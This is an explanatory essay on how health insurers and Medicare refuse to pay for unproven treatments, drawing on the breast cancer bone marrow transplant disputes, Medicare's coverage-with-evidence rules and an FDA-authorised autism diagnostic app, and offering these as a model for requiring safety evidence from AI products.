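# Insurers' refusal to cover unproven medical treatments as a precedent for requiring safety evidence from AI products

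## How does an insurer decide that a treatment is unproven?

Health insurers and public health programmes have long refused to pay for treatments whose benefit nobody has shown, even when a doctor orders them. The prospect of payment has at times pushed manufacturers and researchers to run the missing trials. A payer is a body that pays for other people's medical care, such as, in the United States, a private health insurer or Medicare, the federal programme that mainly serves people aged 65 and over. A coverage decision is a payer's ruling on whether, for whom and on what conditions it will pay for a treatment.

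A similar refusal could in principle work for artificial intelligence. Under the proposal, deployers (the hospitals, banks, government agencies and other organisations that use AI products) or their insurers would reject any product that lacked safety evidence, meaning test results, trials, audits and incident records that bear on how often and how badly it causes harm. The proposal relies on deployers because developers, the companies that build the products, depend on deployers' money. AI products also change far more often than drugs do. Any update to a product's model, instructions, tools or safeguards creates a new version, so every test result is for a particular version.

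Parts of this idea already have advocates. The Institute for Law & AI lists the tools insurers use on their customers, including making safety standards a condition of cover, auditing policyholders and refusing to pay claims. An article on the OECD's AI site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management instead of excluding*, recommends tying cover and price to documented evidence that a business governs its AI well. Writers in Lawfare, however, conclude from the history of cyber insurance that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make firms reduce their risks.

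Three kinds of body in medicine can refuse a product, with different effects. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for drugs and devices, decides whether a company may sell the product. A payer decides only whether it will pay for it. Credence's *Digital Health Technologies* (2023), a coverage policy from a Blue Cross and Blue Shield plan, states that its decisions "concern coverage only" and that the choice of treatment belongs to doctor and patient. However, a patient who cannot afford the treatment may well go without it. A liability insurer pays for harm its customer is responsible for causing to others, rather than for the product itself. If it refuses to cover the product's use, the customer may still use the product but must bear any losses alone.

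That last kind of refusal can come close to a ban. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, many businesses, perhaps most, in effect cannot do what they cannot insure. The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong* reports that some liability insurers have already asked regulators for permission to drop AI losses from general business policies. Still, only the payer withholds the purchase price, and for most AI products the payer is the deployer.

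### The experimental exclusion in private policies

A private insurer's power to refuse coverage comes from its contract with the patient. Many health policies contain an experimental exclusion, a clause that withholds payment for treatments judged experimental or "investigational". The wording varies widely between policies. Black (2007), in *Experimental Breast Cancer Treatments and Health Insurance Coverage*, gives four examples from lawsuits over high-dose chemotherapy with transplants, the best-known dispute over such clauses. One policy excluded any treatment "not generally accepted by the medical community", and another excluded whatever the plan's administrator determined to be experimental. The most precise excluded any treatment still under study in clinical trials for its dose, toxicity, safety or efficacy.

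A dispute usually begins before treatment, when the insurer refuses a request to authorise it. The patient appeals within the company and, if that fails, sues. Black found that in most of these cases the court gave more weight to the contract's terms than to medical opinion. In *Lewis v. Trustmark*, the insurer won on the exact wording of the clause because numerous trials were plainly under way. In *Reed v. Wal-Mart*, the insurer's own expert witnesses could not agree on what "experimental" meant, and the court held the ambiguity against the company that had drafted the policy. But vague wording does not always help the patient. In *Healthcare America Plans v. Bossemeyer*, the contract gave the administrator discretion to interpret the term, and the court upheld the refusal even though many physicians regarded the treatment as accepted.

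Premera's *Technology Review* (2023) shows how detailed such a definition can be. Premera, the Blue Cross insurer for Alaska and most of Washington State, treats a service as experimental on any one of five grounds:

- it needs FDA approval and lacks it;
- it is subject to oversight by an institutional review board, the committee that supervises research on human subjects;
- no reliable evidence demonstrates that it is effective;
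- trials of its dose, toxicity, safety or efficacy are still running;
- the reliable evidence indicates that more research must come before anyone can class it as equal to conventional treatment or better.

Two of these grounds depend only on whether the treatment is being researched, so a trial that may eventually prove the treatment works counts against it until the trial ends. Hospital paperwork that describes the treatment as research can also count against it. At another Blue plan, BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee, the medical director who rules on a case may rely on the treatment protocol and the patient's consent form as well as published studies, according to the plan's *Investigational Services*.

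### The Blue Cross Blue Shield criteria

One medical director cannot review the literature on every new treatment, so insurers share the work through technology assessments, which are structured reviews of the evidence on a treatment or device. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, the federation to which Premera belongs, founded its Technology Evaluation Center for this purpose in 1985. The center was producing 20 to 25 assessments a year, according to *Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, Technology Evaluation Center (TEC)*, a 2007 profile by AHRQ, the federal health research agency. Most of the 18 people on the center's advisory panel were medical experts with no affiliation to a payer.

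In 2019, Premera removed the center's assessments from its list of resources and added Evidence Street, a newer service from the association. It kept the center's five criteria, which most of its contracts list as the test for whether a service is investigational. A treatment must meet all five to avoid that label.

1. "The technology must have final approval from the appropriate governmental regulatory bodies." A drug still in trials fails here, and so does one with only an interim approval. An approved drug that doctors want to use for a different disease can pass, because the approved use need not match the use under review. So can a new surgical technique, if the law requires no approval for it.

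2. The evidence "must permit conclusions concerning the effect of the technology on health outcomes". Reviewers look for well-designed studies in peer-reviewed journals. A treatment fails if its support consists of a handful of recoveries, or of a trial that tracked some laboratory reading with no established link to how patients fare. A medical society's endorsement does not rescue it, since reviewers give such opinions only the weight of the evidence behind them.

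3. "The technology must improve the net health outcome." Here the studies are good enough to interpret and the answer is bad. A drug that shrinks tumours but kills as many patients through its side effects as it saves would fail.

4. "The technology must be as beneficial as any established alternatives." Beating a placebo is not enough if an older treatment does better still.

5. "The improvement must be attainable outside the investigational settings." An operation that succeeds only in the hands of the specialists who ran the trial fails, because the payer will be paying for it in ordinary hospitals.

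Other Blue plans use nearly the same text, with small but important changes. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Technology Evaluation Criteria* requires evidence for a specific diagnosis, so good results in one disease do not count as evidence for another. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts' *Medical Technology Assessment Guidelines* adds to the fourth criterion a requirement that the technology be as cost-effective as alternatives with a similar outcome.

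The second criterion bears most directly on AI. A treatment that fails it may still work, but the payer refuses to cover it because nobody can tell. Whoever wants the payment has the burden of proof, and a lack of published evidence is a reason to refuse. A deployer that followed the same rule could turn down an AI product without showing that it was dangerous.

### Medicare's test and how Medicare applies it

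Medicare decides what to cover under a statute, rather than under a contract as private insurers do. The law that created the programme in 1965 bars it from paying for items or services that are "not reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury", in the wording reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Exclusions from Coverage and Medicare as Secondary Payer*. For some years the phrase caused little trouble because the private contractors that process Medicare's claims deferred to doctors and settled disagreements informally.

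Palmetto GBA, a Medicare contractor, defines "reasonable and necessary" for doctors in its *E/M Weekly Tip* as care that follows accepted standards of practice, takes place in a suitable setting, comes from qualified staff, and meets but does not exceed the patient's need. This definition doesn't specify how much evidence a new device requires. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the health secretary has discretion over both what is reasonable and necessary and how to decide it, by general rule or case by case. *Medicare Program; Revised Process for Making National Coverage Determinations* (2013) quotes that ruling and explains how the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, uses this discretion.

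Where no general rule exists, a Medicare contractor can judge each claim on the patient's medical record. It can also issue a local coverage determination, which applies across its region. Chapter 13 of CMS's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2019) sets out the procedure for local determinations: a proposal, public comment, an advisory committee, an open meeting, and a final decision with a response to the comments. A national coverage determination binds every contractor, but CMS opened only three or four a year between 2018 and 2021 (Sexton, Perl and colleagues, *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration to Medicare*, 2023).

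The national process usually begins with a conversation between the would-be applicant and CMS staff, which CMS encourages. A significant share of applicants then withdraw or rewrite their requests, some because they recognise that the evidence would not persuade CMS. Published refusals therefore show only part of the payer's influence. The formal request can come from a patient, a manufacturer, a medical society or CMS itself, and it may seek to establish, limit or remove coverage. The applicant must describe the item and its intended patients, name its Medicare benefit category, and submit the scientific evidence.

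CMS's *National Coverage Determination Process & Timeline* describes how a review proceeds. CMS posts a public tracking sheet, and its staff review the evidence. They may commission an outside technology assessment if experts disagree or the staff lack the expertise, and they may refer questions to an independent advisory committee. A proposed decision is due within six months of that posting, or nine if CMS has sought outside help. The public then has 30 days to comment, and CMS must issue its final decision within 60 days after comments close. The whole process generally takes nine to twelve months. By law, CMS must state the basis of the decision, answer the public's comments and release the non-proprietary data it considered.

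Medicare's national determinations often cover a treatment for some patients and not others, depending on their clinical characteristics. CMS can also limit payment to patients treated within an approved study, an arrangement called coverage with evidence development. Anyone may ask CMS to reconsider a national determination, but the request must include scientific evidence that the last review did not consider, or a plausible argument that CMS materially misread the evidence it had. *Information about LCDs and LCD Challenges* describes how patients can challenge local determinations.

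Private insurers do not always follow Medicare's national coverage determinations. Sexton and colleagues cite research on employer-sponsored plans in which about half of the private decisions matched Medicare's, a quarter were stricter and a quarter were looser. Payers can therefore disagree about whether a treatment is proven even when they rely on the same published studies.

### Why payers refuse licensed products

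With few exceptions, CMS will not consider covering a device or drug until the FDA has approved or cleared it for at least one use. CMS's 2013 notice adds that approval or clearance alone does not entitle the product to coverage.

Part of the reason is how devices reach the US market. The FDA clears many of them under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before marketing and claims that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, called the predicate. The FDA can clear a device on that basis without a trial showing that patients live longer or feel better, which is what an insurer wants to know.

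Products that go through full clinical trials can also lack the evidence payers want. *Clearing up the hazy road from bench to bedside* explains that trials for market approval often measure an intermediate result against a placebo, whereas assessments for payers usually emphasize outcomes that matter to patients, compared with the current standard of care. Payers also want to know how well a treatment works in everyday practice (its effectiveness), but most good trials report how well it works under study conditions (its efficacy).

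Canvas Dx, an AI product made by Cognoa, helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months. Its algorithm combines questionnaires completed by a parent, a health care provider and an analyst who watches videos of the child. The FDA authorised it in 2021, but Premera's *Prescription Digital Health Diagnostic Aid for Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) applies the five criteria to it and still classes it as investigational.

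The main study compared the app's output with specialists' diagnoses in 425 children. The app gave no definite answer for 290 of them (68%). Among the remaining 135, it correctly identified autism in 98.4% of the children who had it (sensitivity) and correctly ruled it out in 78.9% of those who did not (specificity). Premera's reviewers objected to a dropout rate of about 40%, missing data, and the lack of a clear account of where the test fits between first concern and diagnosis.

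A second study, in 2025, tested the app in ordinary primary care. Of the 80 children who completed it, 42 received a definite result, and all 42 results matched the clinician's diagnosis. Premera called this promising but did not change its decision. The study had no comparison group, its seven clinicians had received rigorous mentoring in diagnosing autism, and many of its authors worked for Cognoa or had financial ties to it. The regulator had licensed the app as an aid to diagnosis, but Premera wanted evidence that the diagnosis helped the child. It refused coverage because neither study showed that children who use the app end up better off.

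The same insurer can reach different decisions under different contracts. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Mississippi also classes Canvas Dx as investigational, but according to its policy, the health plan for federal employees may forbid that label for any FDA-approved device. For those members, the insurer could then judge only whether the device was medically necessary.

Sexton and colleagues followed 281 devices and diagnostics that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2019, nearly all through the two routes it uses for the most novel products. Medicare did not pay directly for 110 of them, including hospital supplies, capital equipment and some software, and existing coverage applied to another 107. The other 64 needed new coverage. By the end of 2022 only 28 had it, and the estimated median wait was 5.7 years.

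Better evidence did not clearly shorten the wait for Medicare coverage. Three years after authorisation, about a quarter of the devices had coverage, whether or not they had top-grade trials behind them. By five years, 48.7% of devices with such trials had coverage, against 28.0% of those without, but the overall difference in time to coverage was not statistically significant. The size of the manufacturer mattered much more. At five years, 67.9% of devices from companies with 200 or more employees had coverage, against 19.4% from smaller ones. The study included only 64 devices, so it could easily have missed a real effect of evidence. It also counted a new billing code as a form of coverage, and 22 of the 28 devices that gained coverage had one, so the results partly reflect how well companies handle paperwork. Even so, the figures fit poorly with the idea that Medicare coverage depends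 only on good science.

Part of the delay comes from manufacturers learning too late what the payer wants. In August, CMS (2026) proposed a pathway called RAPID for certain devices that the FDA has designated as breakthroughs. CMS would join the manufacturer's talks with the FDA before the main study starts and confirm which outcomes would count for Medicare patients. If the device achieved them, CMS would publish a proposed national determination on the day of FDA authorisation, and coverage could begin as soon as 60 days later. An earlier joint review scheme attracted 97 requests, but only two devices had completed it by December 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA, CMS propose new parallel review pathway for breakthrough devices*.

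### Where cost comes in

The American tests described so far are mostly about benefit. Cost enters at the edges, as in the Massachusetts criterion, or in Premera's definition of medical necessity, which rules out a service that costs more than an alternative at least as likely to give equivalent results. In England the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service, puts cost near the centre. For many treatments it works out an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

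(cost of new treatment − cost of old) ÷ (QALYs from new − QALYs from old)

A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is one year of life in full health. A drug that costs £10,000 more than the existing one and yields an extra 0.4 QALYs costs an extra £25,000 per QALY. According to *Innovation as a value in healthcare priority-setting*, the guidance in force around 2019 let a committee cite a drug's innovative nature as a reason to recommend it above £20,000 per QALY. NICE can therefore turn down a treatment that everyone agrees is effective, whereas an insurer applying the five Blue Cross criteria in their standard form would not.

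NICE set up a separate programme for devices in 2009, with the simpler rule that a device should give benefits at lower cost than current practice, or greater benefits at the same cost. Campbell (2013), in *NICE medical technologies guidance*, reported that the programme often did not accept products for evaluation because the evidence for their claimed benefits was so poor. Campbell attributed the lack of good evidence to regulators, who did little to require good research on devices.

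## What happened when insurers refused bone marrow transplants for breast cancer?

In the late 1980s, growing numbers of American doctors began giving women with breast cancer chemotherapy at 2 to 10 times the standard dose. Doses that high destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and leave the patient unable to fight infection, so doctors first took stem cells from the patient's marrow or blood, froze them, and returned them after the chemotherapy. GAO's *Health Insurance* (1996), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, put the cost at $80,000 to more than $150,000 per patient, compared with roughly $15,000 to $40,000 for conventional chemotherapy.

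Doctors reasoned that higher doses of chemotherapy would kill more cancer cells. Transplants were already standard treatment for some leukaemias and lymphomas, and breast cancer that had spread to distant organs (metastatic cancer) was usually fatal. Early studies without comparison groups reported that tumours shrank. In 1993 the oncologist William Peters and colleagues reported that women with less advanced cancer did better after a transplant than earlier patients had done on conventional treatment. But doctors had chosen which women received transplants, and GAO noted that those women might have done better anyway.

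The FDA had no authority over bone marrow transplants for breast cancer because a transplant is a procedure, not a drug or device. That left insurers as the main outside check on the treatment. Its use grew from an estimated 522 patients in 1989 to 4,000 in 1994, as it spread from research centres to smaller hospitals, which could make a good profit on it.

### What the assessments found

The insurers' own reviewers were sceptical early. *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?* (Howard, Kenline and colleagues, 2010) lists technology assessments by the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association in 1988, 1990 and 1994, all of which found too little evidence to prefer transplants to conventional chemotherapy. A literature review by David Eddy in 1992 and an assessment by ECRI, an independent non-profit group, in 1995 reached similar conclusions.

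In 1996 the association issued a favourable assessment. In a randomised trial from South Africa published the year before, tumours reportedly responded in 95% of the women given high-dose treatment and 53% of those given a lower dose. An audit in 2000 found the trial fraudulent, but there were reasons to doubt it even without an audit. It had only 90 patients, and half of the women in its comparison group died within 45 weeks, whereas median survival in earlier reports of standard treatment was 68 weeks, according to *Hematopoietic Cell Transplantation for Breast Cancer*, a coverage policy of the large US insurer Aetna. The insurers' reviewers were therefore right about the evidence for most of the period, but not all of it.

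### The refusals and the lawsuits

Many insurers at first refused to pay, though they were never unanimous. GAO cites a study of 533 women in clinical trials who asked their insurers to cover a transplant between 1989 and 1992. Insurers approved 77% of them at the first request. They did not initially approve the other 23%, even though these women had volunteered for research and the insurers' reviewers wanted more research. Wolf's 1995 law review article on the lawsuits, *Who Should Pay for "Experimental" Treatments?*, quotes John Cova of the Health Insurance Association of America as saying, "It is not the role of insurance to finance research."

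Wolf's cases show that courts could give little weight to an insurer's technology assessment. In *Pirozzi*, Blue Cross relied on its association's criteria, but the court disregarded them because the patient's contract never mentioned them. The judge instead weighed the medical evidence directly, found that the treatment shrank tumours, accepted that shrinkage was associated with longer survival, and ruled that the treatment was not experimental. Later trials did not support the inference that the treatment prolonged survival because it shrank tumours. In *Bucci v. Blue Cross-Blue Shield of Connecticut*, the insurer knew that more than sixty other insurers were paying for the treatment. The court called the insurer's undefined exclusion a "floating standard" and overturned the refusal.

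Insurers also won cases, including *Hasty v. Central States* (1994). Loretta Hasty belonged to a non-profit health fund whose trustees decided on claims. The trustees sent her records to the Pittsburgh Cancer Institute for an independent opinion, and read the medical literature and statements from her oncologist. The institute advised that the medical community did not uniformly endorse the treatment as standard care. The court upheld the refusal, noting that the trustees had reviewed the claim thoroughly and gained nothing by denying it.

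*Fox v. Health Net* concerned Nelene Fox, a 38-year-old mother of three whose breast cancer had spread to the bone marrow. Her doctor expected her to live at most eight months on conventional chemotherapy and suggested a transplant. Health Net, a California health plan, refused to pay, saying the treatment was experimental. It then offered to pay if a different hospital of its choosing accepted her, which would have meant further tests and delay. Friends and relatives raised the money through bake sales and softball tournaments. Fox had the transplant but died while the family's lawsuit was pending.

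The family's lawyers focused on how Health Net had made the decision. The executive responsible for such decisions received a bonus tied to reducing the share of premiums the company spent on care. Health Net denied that the bonus rewarded refusals of particular treatments. Hoff (1994), in *BMT*, adds that Health Net's policy expressly covered bone marrow transplants, and that Fox's doctor withdrew the recommendation, apparently after a phone call from a company executive. In December 1993 the jury awarded $212,000 for breach of contract, $12.1 million in compensation and $77 million in punitive damages, about $89 million in all.

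The verdict frightened the industry, but it was weak evidence about the treatment. Wolf cites a report that the jurors spent little time on whether the transplant was experimental. Health Net later dropped its appeal and settled for an undisclosed sum, so it may have paid far less than $89 million.

Health Net also changed its contract to exclude the treatment by name, an obvious way to avoid arguments over the word "experimental". Courts soon began to reject such exclusions too. Karen Illuzzi Gallinari, a lawyer who advised policyholders, described several of these rulings in Oncology NEWS International's *Courts Deny Specific Exclusions in Health Care Insurance Policies*. In *Henderson v. Bodine Aluminum* (1995), a federal appeals court applied the law against disability discrimination. By Gallinari's account, an employer that wanted to keep the exclusion would need actuarial data, or reliable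 medical evidence that the transplant offered no benefit. This reversed the usual burden of proof, and nobody could have met the new test in 1995 because the trials were still running.

### Mandates, and why twelve insurers paid

State legislatures added to the pressure on insurers. GAO counted seven states that had passed laws on coverage of the transplants by June 1995, and Howard and colleagues put the eventual number at 11. Virginia's law only required insurers to offer coverage, at a higher premium, to customers who asked for it. Six of the first seven laws applied whether or not the patient was in a clinical trial. None of the laws applied to employers that funded their own health plans, because federal law exempts those plans from state mandates.

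In September 1994 the Office of Personnel Management, which runs health benefits for federal workers, required all of its more than 300 health plans to pay for the transplants, whether or not the patient was in a clinical trial. The plans covered over 9 million people. The office acknowledged to GAO that the evidence was mixed. It required coverage mainly because so many plans already paid and it wanted every employee to have the same benefit.

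The National Institutes of Health told GAO that many insurers had earlier paid for transplants only within clinical trials, and that this became untenable largely because of the federal employees' rule. That compromise might have worked. The military's health programme still classed the treatment as experimental and paid only for women who joined one of three randomised trials, much as Medicare later did with a form of lung surgery. Medicare refused to cover the transplants at all, and faced little political backlash because doctors seldom recommended them for elderly patients.

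For its report, GAO interviewed the officials who made coverage decisions at 12 insurers, including some of the country's largest. Seven called the transplant experimental, and four others said it was not yet standard therapy. In general the insurers said they did not normally pay for unproven treatments. All 12 paid for this one, and only one of them required patients to enter a trial. The officials gave these reasons, and many gave more than one:

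| Reason for paying | Insurers, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits or the threat of them | 9 (among the most important reasons for 5) |
| Promising early evidence, as a primary reason | 7 |
| A state mandate covering most of their customers | 3 |
| The treatment had become common practice | 2 |
| The federal employees' decision | 2 |

Six of the 12 insurers had been sued over a refusal before they changed their policies. They told GAO that the cases were expensive, that courts were inconsistent, and that the publicity made them look as if they were denying a dying woman treatment to save money. The survey is small, and officials speaking to a government auditor may have emphasized promising data over their fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Only one of the three insurers under a state mandate said it would have refused coverage without the mandate. At least in this group, lawsuits seem to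 have influenced coverage decisions more than state mandates did.

Patient groups had campaigned for access, with the National Breast Cancer Coalition the one prominent exception. Mayer, a patient advocate who lost two friends after transplants, recalls in her essay *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised* (2005) that the coalition refused to lobby for an unproven treatment. Many people at the time thought it rigid and uncaring.

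### How payment slowed the trials

The National Cancer Institute was sponsoring three randomised trials, which aimed to enrol about 2,000 women at more than 70 institutions. GAO reported that two were enrolling women at about half the planned rate, and that a fourth trial had closed for lack of patients. A registry estimated that about 5% of the women having transplants for breast cancer were in the randomised trials. Howard and colleagues put the share for the whole decade at under 10%.

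A woman had little reason to enter a randomised trial, where she might be assigned to conventional chemotherapy, if her insurer would pay for a transplant anyway and her doctor believed in it. Richard Rettig, co-author of *False Hope* (2007), a history of the episode, makes this argument in Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle*. Mayer likewise believes that use outside trials delayed an answer by years.

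Enrolment figures give some support to the view of GAO's experts that the treatment's wide availability was one reason trials filled slowly. *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation as a First-Line Therapy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) tabulates 14 randomised trials in women whose cancer had not spread to distant organs. The largest American trial enrolled 785 patients between 1991 and 1998, while a Dutch trial enrolled 885 between 1993 and 1999 from a much smaller population. The comparison is rough, because the Dutch trial accepted women with as few as four affected lymph nodes and the American one required ten. Some patients would also have refused randomisation whatever their insurers did.

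### The results of 1999 and after

In the spring of 1999, the American Society of Clinical Oncology released the first results from several large trials. California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER* described five studies. Three found no significant difference between transplants and conventional therapy. A fourth found that transplants slowed relapse but did not significantly improve survival. The fifth, a second study from the South African group, reported that transplants substantially improved survival. News coverage called the findings "far from unequivocal", and the American Cancer Society asked for further analysis.

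Investigators then examined the South African work and concluded that its lead researcher had fabricated the data for both the new study and the trial published in 1995. This removed the main randomised evidence in favour of transplants.

Later research has mostly confirmed the conclusion that transplants did not improve survival. In 2011 Donald Berry and colleagues pooled individual patient records from the randomised trials, and Aetna's policy summarises the results. In 15 trials with 6,210 patients whose cancer had not spread to distant organs, transplants lowered the rate of relapse or death by 13%. The overall death rate was 6% lower, but that difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 13% lower to 2% higher). In six trials of metastatic cancer, the disease took longer to progress with transplants, but median survival was not significantly different (2.16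 years with transplants and 2.02 years without).

The treatment delayed relapse, but it also killed some patients. Wang and colleagues found that deaths caused by treatment were about 3.4 times as likely in the transplant groups, which may explain why patients in those groups had fewer relapses but did not clearly live longer.

Whether transplants help some women with breast cancer is still an open question. Wang and colleagues report in a *Correction* (2012) to their paper that Berry's analysis showed a 33% lower risk of death among women whose tumours lacked both hormone receptors and HER2, a protein that drives some breast cancers. According to Aetna's summary of the same analysis, no subgroup had a significant survival benefit. Anyone who examines enough subgroups will find one that looks promising by chance, and Wang and colleagues warn against using such results to choose treatments.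 The benefit could be real, but new trials are unlikely because hardly anyone now asks for the treatment.

### Who stopped the transplants?

Howard and colleagues studied how American hospitals gave up the procedure, using a registry of 15,847 transplants for breast cancer performed at 200 centres between 1994 and 2005. The registry's managers estimate that it captured about 60% of American transplants of this type. Monthly numbers peaked in March 1998 and fell steeply after the society's meeting in May 1999. A year later, they were below 20% of the peak.

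Insurers had little to do with the decline in transplants. Aetna withdrew coverage only in May 2000, after most of the decline had happened. Howard and colleagues also looked at when each of 122 hospitals stopped performing them. The median time to stopping, counted from January 1999, was 14 months in states with coverage mandates and 15 months across the whole sample, and the difference between mandate states and the rest was not statistically significant. If refusals to pay had driven the decline, hospitals in mandate states should have continued performing transplants for longer.

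Most hospitals do not seem to have made a deliberate decision either. In the two years before a typical hospital stopped, its monthly average fell from 1.6 transplants to about 0.6, which suggests that patients and referring doctors were losing interest. Hospitals that had taken part in the trials were, if anything, slower to stop, taking a median of 21 months. Some may have been finishing other studies, and some had specialists whose careers depended on the procedure.

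Transplant use fell unusually quickly. Three years after a large trial linked the blood-pressure drug doxazosin to heart problems, prescriptions were still at 78% of their peak, and prescriptions for hormone replacement therapy were at 62% two years after the second of two negative trials. Howard and colleagues suggest that transplants fell faster because they were so unpleasant and dangerous. Patients had strong reasons of their own to avoid them once they no longer expected a benefit. If a treatment is easy to take, bad results alone might reduce its use much less, and a payer's refusal could matter more.

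### How many women had the treatment?

Published totals for how many patients had the transplant differ by a factor of two. Mayer gives more than 20,000 American women, Rettig's interview gives about 30,000, and Michelle Mello and Troyen Brennan give more than 41,000 patients in a 2001 *Health Affairs* article.

If the registry's 15,847 cases were 60% of the total, American hospitals performed about 26,000 transplants for breast cancer from 1994 onwards. GAO's estimates for 1989 and 1994 imply perhaps 7,000 to 10,000 more in the five years before that, depending on how steadily the numbers grew. The total would be 33,000 to 36,000 procedures, on somewhat fewer women because some had two transplants. By this rough calculation, 20,000 is too low, 30,000 is about right, and 41,000 looks high for the United States. However, the 60% share is itself an estimate, and a lower share would raise the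 total.

### Would a firmer refusal have worked?

The usual lesson drawn from this history is that insurers were right and should have kept refusing coverage. Continued refusal would have spared many women a toxic treatment that did not clearly lengthen their lives. It might also have filled the trials sooner. Howard and colleagues think faster enrolment would probably have shown before 1999 whether the treatment worked.

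If insurers had refused to cover any transplants, even in trials, they would have blocked the evidence along with the treatment. The National Cancer Institute sponsored the three main American trials, but someone still had to pay for the patients' care. Some insurers had already tried the policy most likely to help, which was to cover transplants only in trials. GAO found that many insurance officials were open to paying for some trials, provided that all insurers shared the cost and the research met strict standards.

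Refusal also hurt patients, who could do nothing about the missing evidence, instead of putting pressure on someone who could produce it. No company owned the transplant or needed a successful trial to sell it, and hospitals could earn money from the procedure without proving that it worked. A drug or an AI product, by contrast, usually has a single seller that loses revenue when buyers refuse and can pay for the tests that would change their minds.

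Caution also had drawbacks. Supporters of the transplants told GAO that most procedures in common use had never been through randomised trials, and that dying patients could not wait years for results. Howard and colleagues, who favour such trials, point out that kidney transplantation needed more than 50 years of trial and error before doctors stopped regarding it as experimental. A strict rule applied early might have ended it. The oncologist Yago Nieto still argued in *The verdict is not in yet* (2003) that the breast cancer trials needed longer follow-up before anyone drew firm conclusions.

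The insurers had no way to refuse together. Each faced its own patients in court, under its own contract wording, and its competitors' decisions to pay became an argument against it. Two of the insurers in GAO's survey paid partly because the treatment had become common, and the federal government then cited widespread coverage as a reason to require everyone else to cover it. Early decisions to pay, some made under legal threat, thus became evidence that the treatment was accepted.

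Some state mandates have outlasted the use of transplants for breast cancer. In its current policy, Aetna again classes this use as experimental but covers it in trials that the National Cancer Institute or the FDA has sponsored or authorised. Aetna also says it will cover the transplants outside trials where a state mandate still requires it.

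## Can payment be tied to gathering the missing evidence?

Under coverage with evidence development, Medicare pays for a treatment only within an approved study, which is a middle course between paying for an unproven treatment and refusing it. The study can be a registry, a running database of people who receive the treatment and how they fare. The US military's health programme took a similar approach to breast cancer transplants, as Germany does with its provisional listing of health apps.

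### The legal basis and the study rules

The law bars Medicare from paying for care that is not "reasonable and necessary" but makes an exception for certain research. CMS's current guidance, *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024), explains that Medicare may pay for whatever is reasonable and necessary to carry out research that falls under the mandate of the health research agency AHRQ. A treatment can therefore fail the ordinary test and still qualify for payment as part of an approved study. CMS requires such a study as a condition of payment through a national coverage determination, with the usual public comment, and commits not to do so when the evidence already justifies less restrictive coverage.

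The guidance lists 17 conditions for a qualifying study, most of them familiar to people who run clinical trials. The sponsor registers the study publicly, gives CMS the full protocol and analysis plan before the study starts, and commits to a schedule of milestones. Participants must resemble the Medicare patients who would receive the treatment, and where feasible the data should come from where those patients normally get care. The main outcome must matter to patients. A scan or laboratory reading can replace it only if there is good reason to think the reading predicts that outcome. The sponsor also agrees with CMS and AHRQ on how large an effect would count as success, publishes the results within 12 months of the study's primary completion date, and shares the data.

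CMS does not always require a randomised trial. Since 2024 it has asked for a study design that is "fit for purpose", which can be an observational study with good statistical methods. But it warns that isolating a treatment's effect is often impossible without a comparison group.

Medicare pays for the treatment itself, and the patient pays the usual share. Medicare's general policy on clinical trials is less generous. It covers routine care in certain federally funded trials but not usually the product under test, according to Hodes, Buracchio and Ling (2026) in *The Federal Role in Bringing Breakthrough Treatments to Patients*, a joint presentation by officials from three federal health agencies. Neither policy settles who pays to design the study, collect the data and analyze the results. Sponsors and patients take part voluntarily, so CMS can offer to pay for treatment within a study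 but cannot require anyone to run one.

The condition remains until CMS reconsiders the national determination, using the study results and any other evidence, and removes the condition. In its 2024 guidance, CMS states that the condition should not last indefinitely and encourages sponsors to plan interim analyses so that it can act sooner, but it sets no deadline.

### Lung volume reduction surgery

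This kind of arrangement had its strongest success before the formal programme existed. Emphysema destroys the air sacs in the lungs and leaves patients short of breath. In lung volume reduction surgery, surgeons cut away 20% to 35% of each lung so that the healthier remainder can work better. American surgeons quickly adopted the operation in the mid-1990s, encouraged by studies without comparison groups. Medicare stopped paying for it, then agreed to pay only for patients in a randomised trial, the National Emphysema Treatment Trial.

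The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Medicare ran the trial together. NIH funded the research, and Medicare paid for the patients' care. NewYork-Presbyterian, a participating hospital, called this an "unprecedented collaboration" in its announcement, *Patients With Severe Emphysema Benefit From Surgery, Government Study Shows* (2003).

Every patient first completed a course of pulmonary rehabilitation. Investigators at 17 medical centres then randomly assigned 1,218 of them to surgery or continued medical treatment. Those patients were 32.2% of the people screened, according to CMS's *Evidence tables*, and 95.4% of the 608 assigned to surgery had the operation. An independent board monitored the results as they came in.

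In 2001, the board identified a group of patients for whom the operation was especially dangerous. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, these patients could breathe out no more than 20% of the predicted amount of air in one second. They also had either emphysema spread evenly through the lungs or very poor transfer of gas into the blood. They made up 140 of the 1,033 patients enrolled by then, and were split equally between surgery and medical treatment. *Patients at high risk of death after lung-volume-reduction surgery* (2001), the trial's report on them, reported that 16% of the surgery patients died within 30 days, compared with none of those given medical treatment. The trial stopped enrolling such patients.

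The full results came out in 2003. On average, surgery neither lengthened nor shortened life. *A randomized trial comparing lung-volume-reduction surgery with medical therapy for severe emphysema* (2003) reports 0.11 deaths per person-year in both groups. Within 90 days, 7.9% of the surgical patients had died, compared with 1.3% of the others, but by the end of follow-up 26% of each group had died, according to NEJM Clinician (2003). Surgical patients were more likely to have gained exercise capacity after two years.

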